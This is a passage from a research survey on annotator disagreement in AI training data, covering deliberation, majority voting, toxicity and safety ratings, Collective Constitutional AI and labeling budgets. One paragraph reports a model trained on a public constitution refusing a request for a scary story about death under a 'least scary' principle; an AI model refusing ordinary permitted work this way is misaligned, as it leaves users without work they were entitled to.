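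Groups were less likely to agree when members attributed the dispute to personal taste, an unclear definition or contradictory evidence. If everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of the odds when nobody did. But members gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. When groups did agree on a sentence, they were more likely to be right if they attributed the dispute to missing context, and less likely if they thought settling it required expertise.

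*Judgment Sieve* (2023) separates ambiguity, which more context can reduce, from differences in perspective, for which it cites discussion as a remedy. Results from Schaekermann and colleagues suggest that discussion has limits, since the disputes that people attributed to taste were among the hardest to settle.

Overall, however, disagreements about sarcasm were no harder to settle than those about where people had lived. Groups can evidently agree even when there is no official answer.

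### Better reasons or social pressure

An annotator may change a label because of a good argument, or to avoid being the odd one out. Pressure to conform can produce perfect agreement on its own. Suppose that 60% of people find a comment offensive and that annotators discuss it in groups of three. About 28% of groups are unanimous from the start. If a lone dissenter always gives in, every group ends up unanimous, but about 35% of them call the comment inoffensive. Each group's label is then the same as a majority vote without discussion. Agreement rises although nobody's values have changed, as with NVIDIA's deletion of outlying ratings.

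Annotators can more easily keep a dissenting view when their final labels are private. Schaekermann and colleagues gave annotators pseudonyms and hid everyone's final choices until all had chosen. But they promised a $0.50 bonus for each case in which the whole group chose the correct answer, which gave dissenters a financial reason to go along with the others.

They also showed a separate set of 26 people how others had voted and let them change their own labels without any discussion. Their accuracy did not detectably improve, so the gain in the main experiment probably came from the discussion and not from people learning that they were outnumbered. The result is weaker evidence about pressure to conform, because the sample was small and people who switch to join a majority may be wrong as often as right, which would leave average accuracy unchanged.

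Schaekermann and colleagues also examined who gave way in 136 cases where two people had initially disagreed with a third. The original majority prevailed about half the time, and they conclude that their method discourages groupthink. (Their statistics imply that the majority prevailed in either 73 or 63 of the cases.) However, they counted cases that the dissenter won together with cases that stayed unresolved. If most of these stayed unresolved, dissenters often held out but seldom persuaded anyone.

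Their published data would allow a better test, because up to 16 separate groups discussed each of the most ambiguous reviews. If annotators are persuaded by reasons, groups discussing the same review should tend towards the same label, whichever side started with two people. If they give in to pressure, each group should choose the label its majority started with.

Transcripts can help too, but they are hard to interpret because someone who gives in politely may write much the same thing as someone who is convinced. Chen and colleagues read their annotators' chats and attributed 79% of changed answers about sentences to a convincing argument, 18% to a better understanding of the rules and 3% to agreement about what something in the sentence meant.

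People who learn a better reason from discussion should also judge later items more accurately on their own. When Chen and colleagues tested this with new sentences, accuracy was 73.9% among people who had discussed earlier ones and 66.7% among people who had seen no arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant. People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have learned a better reason. Schaekermann and colleagues cite a study of jurors in which requiring a unanimous verdict led to more changes of mind and more confidence in the verdict.

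Researchers can't check whether discussing a value-laden task moved people towards the right answer, so they have to rely more on private labels and on who gives way. If members of a minority repeatedly gave way on comments about their own group, whatever the arguments, the consensus labels would lose the perspective those members were included to provide.

### Eye specialists and 1.7 million photographs

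In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) used a small set of discussed labels alongside a large ordinary dataset. They studied diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade in five steps from photographs of the retina. They had 1,665,151 images with ordinary grades and 3,737 with adjudicated grades. Three retina specialists graded each adjudicated image alone, then discussed every disagreement until they all agreed.

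The specialists graded another 1,813 usable images in the same way to test the model. Discussion overturned the majority's grade on 113 images, and 97 of these moved to a more severe grade. On 80 images, the majority had seen no disease, but the final grade was mild or moderate. Since there were only three graders, one specialist must have prevailed over the other two each time.

The dissenter's ability to point to something in the photograph explains this better than social pressure does, at least if that pressure comes from being outnumbered. When Krause and colleagues compared the specialists' consensus with a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, the most common reason they differed was an overlooked microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Before discussion, the specialists' own majority vote had missed 11.9% of cases of moderate or worse disease.

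The researchers trained the model on the ordinary grades and used the adjudicated ones to choose settings such as image resolution and network design. The table shows how well three versions of the model detected moderate or worse disease, measured by ROC AUC.

| Labels used for the test | Original model | With higher resolution | With all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
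| Specialists' consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

Krause and colleagues credit the adjudicated images with a substantial improvement, but the final model also had sharper images, more training data and a newer design. They didn't tune a comparison model with ordinary grades, so we can't tell how much of the gain from 0.942 to 0.986 came from adjudication. They left training on adjudicated grades to future work.

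Their results do show how a small consensus set can help developers make better choices. When they tested models for detecting any disease, higher resolution improved the AUC by less than 1% if the test labels came from majority votes. With adjudicated labels, it raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984. The majority had probably missed some of the same tiny lesions as the low-resolution model, so a model that found them got no credit. A developer who relied on majority votes might have decided that sharper images weren't worth the extra computing. The adjudicated set used to guide the model's design was 0.22% of the size of the training set.

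This applies only partly to values, because a disease grade depends on physical facts. A microaneurysm is either there or not, and other kinds of scan can help settle some disputes. If one annotator persuades two others that a joke is offensive, no similar test can show whether they were right to change their minds.

Even so, the specialists agreed on some labels by convention. They found that the standard definitions didn't always settle whether an image was moderate or severe, and many disputes ended once they adopted more precise ones. They also had to decide how close to the center of the retina certain deposits must be to count as a sign of swelling that needs referral. They set the limit at two disc diameters (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye) for the images that guided the model's design, and at one for the test images. Agreeing on a value label is often more like choosing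 a rule of this kind than like spotting a lesion.

### A constitution by public vote

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (October 2023) describes an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in AI. The experiment used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares pairs of answers according to written principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The model's choices replace some of the labels that people would otherwise supply.

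For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but included only people who had already read about or discussed generative AI. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants could add their own after voting on existing ones. Removing duplicates and unusable suggestions left 275 statements. Participants voted to agree, disagree or pass, but they did not discuss anything, so this was an experiment in finding broad support without deliberation.

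Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement s, the researchers then multiplied the estimated shares of each group that agreed:

score(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

They kept statements that scored at least about 0.723, a cutoff that gave the public constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's existing one. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.765 and is included. A statement backed by 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one scores 0.57 and is excluded, even though more than 80% of all participants support it.

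*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This is slightly unfair, because the smaller group could block a statement that an ordinary majority vote would have passed. But a minority spread across both groups lacks this protection. If 10% of each group reject a statement and everyone else agrees with it, it scores 0.81 and is included, even if it affects those 10% most.

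The final 75 principles leave out divisive statements, including one that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The groups didn't agree on either, so the constitution takes no position on which should come first. Statements about prioritizing marginalized communities and protecting offensive speech are also missing. Huang and colleagues point out that they could have kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight in training, which would have resembled using soft labels.

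The remaining principles are often so general that people could agree on the wording and still disagree about cases. Under one principle, the model should choose the "least scary" response. The resulting model refused the researchers' request for a very scary story about death, while the model trained on Anthropic's own principles told one. The people who supported the principle may not have meant to rule out scary stories. The constitution also has no rule for resolving conflicts between principles, so this is left to the model.

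### How the public model compared

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their ideas. The model with the public constitution scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% on school math, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the standard model. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. Their harm ratings differed by 22 points, a barely significant gap equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues write that the standard model was less harmful, but they label the same score as harmfulness in a table.

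The public model showed less social bias than the standard model in all nine categories of a standard test. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, possibly because the public constitution, unlike the standard one, had a principle about people with disabilities. The public model was also more likely to answer some contested factual questions. For example, it answered that the moon landings had happened, while the standard model responded that it had no view.

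On opinion surveys, however, the public model's answers matched Americans' answers less closely than the standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public principles favored impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. A model can therefore follow the public's wishes about how it should behave while reflecting the public's opinions less closely.

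Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow particular principles. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting participants deliberate, and showing them examples of a model's behavior, might produce a more considered result.

### The price of a discussed label

None of the works here compares deliberated labels for a value-laden task with a crowd-labeled dataset that cost the same. The prices in these experiments give a rough idea of how much deliberation would have to improve labels. Chen and colleagues paid $1.20 for two people to answer a question, justify their answers and discuss it once. The same money buys 24 single labels on different items at $0.05 each. By the effective-sample rule, n(1 − 2e)², those 24 labels are more useful than one perfect label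 unless the random error rate e is above about 40%.

So if discussion is worth paying for when collecting training data, the main reason must be that it corrects mistakes annotators share or changes how they apply a standard. Developers could reduce the cost by having people discuss only the items on which they disagree, as all three crowd experiments did, but this would miss unanimous mistakes, as would Waseem's plan to send experts only the split votes.

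A fair experiment would train one model on discussed labels and another on crowd labels that cost the same. It would also record annotators' private labels before and after discussion. As in the earlier comparisons, the source of the test labels could favor one of the models.

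## Toxicity and safety ratings: what majority votes remove

In a discussion, one annotator who notices something can persuade the rest. In a vote among five, that annotator needs two allies, and chance largely decides whether they are there. Suppose a comment insults a group that makes up 13% of a pool of annotators, and a developer draws five annotators at random. The probability that exactly k of them belong to the group is

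P(k) = C(5, k) × 0.13^k × 0.87^(5 − k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from five. This gives about 50% for no members, 37% for one and 11% for two. Members of the group form a majority on only about 1.8% of items. Paying for more annotators makes this rarer still: with 11 per item, the figure is about 0.1%.

How much the group loses depends on how far its judgments differ from other people's. If 80% of its members and 40% of everyone else find a comment toxic, a majority vote of five raters marks it toxic 41% of the time, compared with 32% for a panel with no members. Some insults are harder for outsiders to recognize. If 90% of members but only 10% of others find a comment toxic, the vote marks it toxic about 6% of the time, compared with 99% for a panel of only members.

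### Annotators whom the majority label fits badly

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels on the same items. Agreement varied widely. When 82 annotators judged whether Reddit posts expressed disgust, 27 of them had a kappa below 0.3. When 1,481 annotators judged whether texts were positive or negative, more than 450 agreed about as poorly with the majority. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. But some of the annotators with low agreement were probably careless or had misunderstood the task, as the researchers accept.

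The positive-or-negative dataset also recorded annotators' backgrounds. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant gap. But scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.26. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen white annotator would agree with the majority label more than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Political moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38. These differences were not significant, and neither was the difference between men and women.

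In this dataset, majority labels did not reflect many individuals' judgments but represented the groups fairly equally. Judging toxicity could divide people more sharply than judging whether a text is positive.

### Beliefs predict toxicity ratings better than race does

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answer questions about their attitudes. Five posts, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", were prejudiced against Black people but contained no swearing. The table shows how well annotators' characteristics predicted how offensive they rated these five posts. The last column gives the approximate share of the variation between annotators that each characteristic accounts for. These shares were calculated from the published effect sizes.

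| Characteristic | Direction of effect on offensiveness rating | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Lower | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | Higher | 20% |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | Lower | 16% |
| Conservative politics | Lower | 14% |
| Being a woman | Higher | 2% |
| Being Black | Higher | 1% |

The figure for race is low partly because only 13% of the annotators were Black. The gap in ratings was also modest, with Black annotators giving the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white annotators 3.59.

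On posts in African American English, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly. Recruiting more Black annotators might therefore reduce the dialect bias in Twitter's hate speech datasets less than one would hope. Conservatives rated posts that merely contained swearing as more offensive than liberals did, the reverse of the pattern for racist posts. A pool with more conservatives would be more lenient towards racist posts and stricter towards profanity.

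These results complicate the case for preserving dissenting labels, because an opinion that few annotators hold may not be that of a vulnerable group. The annotators who found the prejudiced posts harmless tended to score high on racist beliefs, and a developer who keeps every label keeps theirs too. Those labels belong in a dataset that records the spread of opinion, but a platform that wants to protect the people under attack has little reason to give them weight.

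### DICES: 123 judgments of each conversation

Most datasets have too few labels per item to show what any group thinks of it. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains people's conversations with a chatbot, with safety ratings from a large, demographically varied pool of annotators. In one part, 123 annotators rated each of 350 conversations, for a total of 43,050 ratings. A group that made up 13% of this pool would supply about 16 ratings per conversation.

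A second part has 990 conversations and 173 annotators from the United States and India. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces one of its questions. Annotators answered yes, no or unsure to whether the chatbot's last response was unsafe for any reason, including harmful content, bias and misinformation. In the example, a friendly exchange about whether somebody was all right ended with the chatbot writing, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Some readers might find this considerate and others cold, but neither reaction obviously concerns safety.

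In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between annotator groups in how they rated the 350 conversations. They took the majority vote within each group, then fitted a short set of rules that predicted when the group would call a response unsafe. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Annotators with a college education judged this unsafe, while those with a high school education or less judged it safe.

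Most groups had rules that identified responses the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Such comparisons can mislead when a group is closely divided. If each of 25 people has a 45% chance of calling a response unsafe, their majority will still call it unsafe about 31% of the time, so two groups with identical views will often reach different verdicts. Oesterling and colleagues checked that each group's distinctive rules applied to the conversations on which it differed from other groups, but rules fitted to the same votes can partly reflect chance. The researchers don't claim that belonging to a group causes anyone's judgment.

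### A model with one output per annotator

Developers can keep each annotator's labels separate until after training. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) did this with the Gab posts that 18 trained annotators had labeled for hate speech. It used the language model BERT to turn each post into a list of 768 numbers, then passed those numbers to 18 output layers, each of which predicted one annotator's label. An ordinary classifier has one output layer, which predicts the majority label.

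In training, the model incurs a penalty only for its predictions of labels that a post actually has, usually three of the 18:

penalty for a post = sum of the prediction errors for the annotators who labeled it

The 18 output layers share the rest of the network, which learns from every post, while each layer learns how one annotator labels posts. For a new post, the model predicts each annotator's label. The developer can count these predictions as votes or use them another way.

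| Model | F1 against majority label | F1 against individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority labels | 57.3 | Not tested |
| 18 separate models | 53.5 | 60.9 |
| One model with 18 output layers | 59.5 | 63.2 |

The shared model predicted the majority slightly better than the ordinary classifier, which was trained directly on majority labels. Training took 22 minutes for the shared model, 21 for the ordinary classifier, and 158 for 18 separate models. The two columns measure different tasks, so the higher numbers on the right don't mean that individuals are easier to predict than majorities. The right column has no score for the ordinary classifier, so the results don't show how much the separate outputs improved predictions of individuals.

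Keeping dissenters also did not make the model more sensitive to hate. The two main models classified 1,945 posts differently. In 58% of these, only the ordinary classifier flagged a post that most annotators had not considered hateful. But the new model also missed about 430 hateful posts that the ordinary classifier caught, and caught only about 150 that the ordinary classifier missed. Every annotator of the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" labeled it hate speech, but only 44% of the new model's predicted votes were for hate speech.

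The separate outputs were more useful for showing where people would disagree. If n₁ predicted annotators say yes and n₀ say no, the variance of their votes is

n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀)²

which is 0 when they are unanimous and 0.25 when they split evenly. It averaged 0.049 when the model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 when it didn't. A platform could send posts with a high variance to a person.

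The method needs many labels from each annotator. The annotators of the Gab posts had each supplied about 4,800. In the emotion-labeling data, some of the 82 annotators had labeled fewer than 100 items, and the model beat the ordinary classifier on only two of six tasks. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the model did better than the classifier on four tasks, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

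Muhumuza and colleagues had less success with the HateXplain posts. They gave a model 106 outputs, one for every annotator with at least 50 training posts, and averaged the predictions. On unanimous posts, the averaged predictions were 82.6% accurate, compared with 80.1% for a model trained on majority labels. They were less accurate than that model on split posts (54.5% against 57.9%), especially those where the majority had voted "offensive" (24.5% against 45.4%).

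Fifty examples may be too few to learn a person's standard. The researchers acknowledge that averaging the outputs also merges the views the model was built to keep separate. And because they measured accuracy against the majority label, a correct prediction of a dissenter's label would have counted as an error. The new model was at least less confident in its mistakes on posts that divided annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive", with an average confidence of 0.50 compared with 0.71.

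### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* adds a way for developers to decide whose predicted votes count. Its model was trained on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. Most of the 17,280 annotators had rated only about 20 comments, so the model uses a technique from film recommendation systems. It predicts an annotator's rating from the text of the comment and what it has learned about that person and the groups they belong to, such as women or conservatives.

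The developer then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women. The software draws annotators at random to fill the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result. It also reports how many juries reached a different verdict, and finds the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict.

In a test, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the annotators in the original dataset, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. The second figure is large because the original share was tiny. The juries changed 14% of the classifications.

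The model's predictions for individual jurors were wrong by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone. It was also more accurate on the combined labels, the conventional test, with an average error of 0.27 compared with the standard model's 0.41.

The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better, since no neutral standard exists for checking them. Reserving a few seats may change less than a developer expects. In one of the paper's scenarios, a platform gives four of twelve seats to the group a news story is about. If 90% of that group and 10% of others find a comment toxic, the expected count is 4.4 votes out of 12, which is short of a majority. To change the outcome, the group would need most of the seats, or the platform would have to act on fewer than half the votes.

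The jurors' ratings are also predictions. With about 20 ratings per person, the model must rely heavily on group membership to predict how many of the jurors would respond. An error in how it predicts a group's reactions would affect every juror from that group, and sampling more juries wouldn't correct it.

### Training on every rating or on the majority's

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of ways to handle disagreement in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. The chatbot had no safety training, so many of its answers were objectionable. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Together they gave 5,475 toxicity ratings to 1,761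 answers, or about three per answer. Annotators disagreed on roughly 85% of the answers.

The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and fine-tuned seven language models on them, using a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers. The table shows the average change in toxicity score from before fine-tuning.

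| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First annotator's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority vote did, and by six times as much as filtering for full agreement. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal that majority votes suppress.

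The amount of data could explain part of this. If each model trained on everything its rule kept, the first had 5,475 ratings and the last had about 260 answers. Filtering for unanimity would then have failed largely because it discarded 85% of the dataset.

Averaging and majority vote both reduce each answer to one rating, so the quantity of data is a poorer explanation for the gap between them. Averaging still did almost as well as keeping every rating. It can hide disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3, but it gives each annotator some influence over an answer's toxicity score. If two people rate an answer 2 and one rates it 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3. In another experiment, the researchers kept every rating but reduced the five-point scale to agree or disagree, and toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242. Much of the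 benefit may therefore come from finer-grained ratings.

Majority vote barely improved on using one person's rating, which is surprising if voting removes random error. But with about three annotators and five possible ratings, many answers would have had no majority. A vote on a yes-or-no question with more annotators might have done better.

The test also relied on a single language model to judge toxicity. This judge agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but a low toxicity score doesn't show that the tested model represents dissenting annotators. Other comparisons found much smaller effects. Zhang and colleagues' reward models for HelpSteer2 were about equally accurate whether trained on majority or individual preferences, and in ModelCitizens a majority vote that included outsiders did almost as well as the labels of the targeted groups alone.

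Ali and colleagues also trained models on one group's ratings at a time, using the same amount of data for each group. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. That difference is less than half the 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority vote.

### What happens if the dissenters win

In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) took two datasets of sexist posts and gave each post the label that the fewest annotators had chosen, instead of the majority label. They don't recommend this for ordinary use, but it shows which judgments a majority vote removes.

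In the first dataset, where five annotators had labeled each post, the change increased the share of sexist posts only from 31.5% to 34.3%. It had a much larger effect on the language model RoBERTa, which labeled 28.3% of posts as sexist after training on majority labels and 48.6% after training on minority labels. A small change in the labels can evidently cause a larger change in a model's output, so a developer who lets dissenters decide the labels may get a model that flags nearly every doubtful post.

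The second dataset had 11 types of sexism. Five of them, including threats, backhanded compliments and support for mistreating individual women, made up 26% of the minority labels but only 11% of the majority labels. When an expert settled the disagreements, their share was still only 12%. Pandya and colleagues conclude that majority votes favor obvious kinds of sexism, such as slurs, over subtler and often more harmful ones. They may be right, but their rule of choosing the least popular label for every post exaggerates the effect, because it produces more of the rarely chosen types even if annotators pick them by mistake.

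They therefore examined 100 disputed posts from each dataset. An expert judged that 69% of the disagreements in the first and 76% in the second were "valid", meaning that somebody could explain and justify the minority label. For example, one reader may see comparing women to delicate flowers as a compliment and another as sexist. In the second dataset, many disagreements were valid only because several of the 11 types fitted the same post, so they are weak evidence of differences in values. The expert also had to imagine the justifications without asking the annotators, and many labels chosen by mistake can be justified afterward. Even by this generous test, 31% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second looked like mistakes.

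### Telling dissent from error

Asking people to label the same item again is the best test for random error. Suppose that annotators contradict their own earlier labels on a share W of items, and that two different annotators disagree on a share D. If everyone is equally inconsistent, two people who hold the same view will disagree with probability W, and two who hold opposite views will disagree with probability 1 − W. The share of cases in which they really hold opposite views is then

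g = (D − W) / (1 − 2W)

In Abercrombie and colleagues' repeat-labeling study, W was 25.6% and D was 31.7%, so g is only about 12.5%. *Jury Learning* cites an analysis of toxicity labels in which much more disagreement remained after a correction for inconsistency, with over a third of annotators on average still disagreeing with a verdict of "toxic".

Repeat labels from the same annotator can't reveal a stable misunderstanding, because someone who misreads a slang word will misread it again. They also cost money that could have been spent on labeling new items.

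Attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer, catch people who aren't reading. Ali and colleagues and Sap and colleagues both used them in their surveys, so inattention is unlikely to explain the patterns they found. But someone who clicks at random will pass three yes-or-no checks one time in eight, and an attentive person can still misunderstand the job. Checks can also do harm if the "right" answer is a value judgment. For example, a developer who dismisses everyone who fails to call a borderline joke offensive keeps only the raters who agree with that judgment.

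If people who share a background or a belief depart from the majority on the same items, their labels are unlikely to be independent mistakes. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within groups using Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but can handle more than two annotators and missing ratings. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among both women and men. Among the other groups, it ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black annotators. No group came close to a common view, so it would be a mistake to treat one woman's rating as "the women's view."

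Oesterling and colleagues found a way to identify some persistent misunderstandings of the task. They fitted rules to each DICES annotator's labels and compared these with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some annotators consistently called a conversation unsafe when the user had written something harmful, even though the chatbot had responded safely. The instructions asked only about the response, so these annotators had probably misunderstood them, but could still have passed any attention check.

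Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly question that invited more such remarks. The experts called these responses safe. Oesterling and colleagues attribute the disputes to gaps in the policy, which had no rule on whether changing the subject was good enough. A developer would retrain the first group of annotators, but would rewrite the policy to resolve the second group's objections.

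The rules are only a plausible account of what annotators were thinking. In a trial with known answers, the method correctly identified a simulated annotator that ignored weapons and another that ignored drugs. Human annotators' reasons are less clear-cut, since someone who marks a whole conversation as unsafe may have misread the instructions or may believe that a chatbot shouldn't remain friendly with a person who writes such things. Oesterling and colleagues accept that an unclear policy is often hard to distinguish from a difference in values, because clarifying a policy means choosing between values.

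### A moderator still has to decide

Even if a platform knows exactly who disagrees and why, it must still decide whether to remove a comment. It could lower the threshold for removal to less than half of the annotators. In the earlier example, 90% of a targeted group and 10% of everyone else find a comment toxic. If two objections out of five are enough, the platform will remove that comment about 27% of the time instead of 6%.

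Lowering the threshold also removes more harmless comments. If each annotator has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless comment, whether by mistake or from unusual taste, its chance of removal rises from 0.9% to 8%. On a platform with 100 harmless comments for every such insult, the lower threshold would catch 21 more of every 100 insults, but for those same 100 insults it would also remove about 730 more harmless comments, including some written by people in the targeted group.

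Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to a model of the majority's judgments. These rules can make a response count as unsafe but never as safe, so they help groups that want more protection. They don't help groups whose ordinary speech the majority wrongly finds offensive, such as speakers of African American English.

Pandya and colleagues argue that the threshold for acting on objections should depend on the setting. A video stream that allows no sexism might act on one objection, while a large social network might require most users to agree before it removes anything. This is sensible, but it moves the value judgment from the annotators to whoever sets the threshold.

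### Does majority voting discriminate?

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data labeling published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They call majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination" and say that it typically favors a Western, white, male perspective.

The review groups papers by theme and doesn't combine their results to estimate the size of the effect. The measurements described above support a weaker claim. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that majority labels matched white annotators' labels slightly better than Black annotators', but found no significant difference between men and women. In Ali and colleagues' data, men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, while politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. Sap and colleagues found that beliefs mattered far more than race.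 The review also cites the finding that a new jury changed 14% of classifications, but that figure doesn't show which group gained from the changes.

Averages can hide serious harm, however. A group might agree with the majority on 98% of comments and be outvoted on nearly all of the other 2%, which could be the insults aimed at it. This would barely lower the overall kappa. To test for it, researchers would need many labels from the targeted group on comments about that group, as in ModelCitizens. In that dataset, outsiders called posts toxic more often than members did, so outvoting the members would usually have led to too much moderation rather than too little.

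Munir and colleagues also write that high agreement scores require eliminating dissenting annotators or labels. Developers often do get high scores that way, as NVIDIA's filtering shows, but Röttger and colleagues raised agreement sharply by using detailed guidelines, without removing any annotators or labels. Those guidelines still settled the value question in advance, so the review's broader complaint holds that somebody has already chosen whose standard applies.

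### Views that never reach the vote

A majority vote starts with a record of dissent that a developer can keep, but a small panel may never produce one. If three experts are drawn at random from a population in which a group makes up 13%, there is a 66% chance that none of them belongs to it. For a new panel of five crowd annotators, the chance is 50%. More importantly, the crowd panel changes from item to item, so about half of the items would have a label from at least one member of the group. When the same three experts label everything, any perspective they lack is missing from the whole dataset, and no later analysis of the labels can reveal it.

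High agreement among such experts is therefore weak evidence that their labels are correct. Munir and colleagues cite research in which academic and clinical experts overestimated how well people with intellectual disabilities would understand simplified texts. Those experts could have agreed perfectly and still been wrong. Munir and colleagues want developers to treat lived experience as a form of expertise, and they cite a study in which volunteers with such experience labeled more accurately than paid crowd annotators.

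Crowds also leave people out. According to research reviewed by Munir and colleagues, about 60% of potential annotators in emerging economies have only a smartphone, and most labeling tasks are unusable on one. Researchers may also drop small groups during analysis. Even Prabhakaran and colleagues, who studied whom majority votes ignore, left out groups with fewer than 50 annotators, which excluded two Middle Eastern annotators and one non-binary annotator. This was statistically reasonable, since nobody can estimate a group's views from one or two people.

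A dataset can also miss views because none of the answers offered to annotators express them. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 15,000 people in five countries, from the project behind the Community Alignment preference dataset. It found that the preferences expressed by 21 leading language models varied much less than people's did. If a model offers two answers that reflect nearly the same values, an annotator with different values can only pick the less objectionable one, and the dataset will record it as that person's preference. Keeping every annotator's choice doesn't solve this problem. The project proposes sampling more varied answers for annotators to compare.

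## Spending a fixed budget: more items or more annotators per item

A second label for one item costs as much as a first label for another, so a developer who can afford 12,000 labels could have 12,000 items labeled once or 4,000 items labeled three times. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis raised the question of how to divide such a budget in 2008 in *Get Another Label?*, which was mainly about using extra labels to make majority votes more accurate. More recent studies also examine how many annotators are needed to capture a spread of opinion. The best split depends on whether the developer wants accurate majority votes or a spread of opinion, and on whether the labels are for training or testing a model.

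### Training on 12,000 labels

In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared these two ways of using 12,000 labels. They simulated a smaller budget by randomly drawing labels from existing datasets with several labels per item. One of their four tasks, deciding whether a text is offensive, required a value judgment. They trained up to three models of very different sizes on each task. The table shows average scores.

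| Task | 12,000 items, one label each | 4,000 items, majority of three | 10,000 items, 1,000 of them relabeled | 12,000 items, full set of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive text | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Finding answers in news articles | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Single labels beat majority votes in all 11 combinations of task and model, though the gaps are small. For sentiment and news articles, they are no larger than the usual variation between training runs. The last column shows that voting had little labeling error to correct. With at least 36,000 labels, three times the budget, it raised the score on offensive text by only half a point.

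Single labels also come out ahead under the effective-sample rule, n(1 − 2e)², at every random error rate e below one half. If each label is wrong with probability e, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. At e = 0.2 this is 10.4%, so 4,000 majority labels are worth about 2,500 clean ones, while 12,000 single labels are worth about 4,300.

This calculation assumes that the items are free. If someone has to write each conversation first, collecting more labels on fewer items can be better. At e = 0.2, three labels per item are better than one once producing an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label.

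Chen and colleagues also tested a compromise, shown in the third column of scores. They had 10,000 items labeled once, trained a model on them, and picked the 1,000 items whose labels were least likely according to the model. They collected two more labels for each of these and used the majority label. This did slightly better than single labels on every task. With one of the models, they also tried relabeling 1,000 random items, which did worse than relabeling none.

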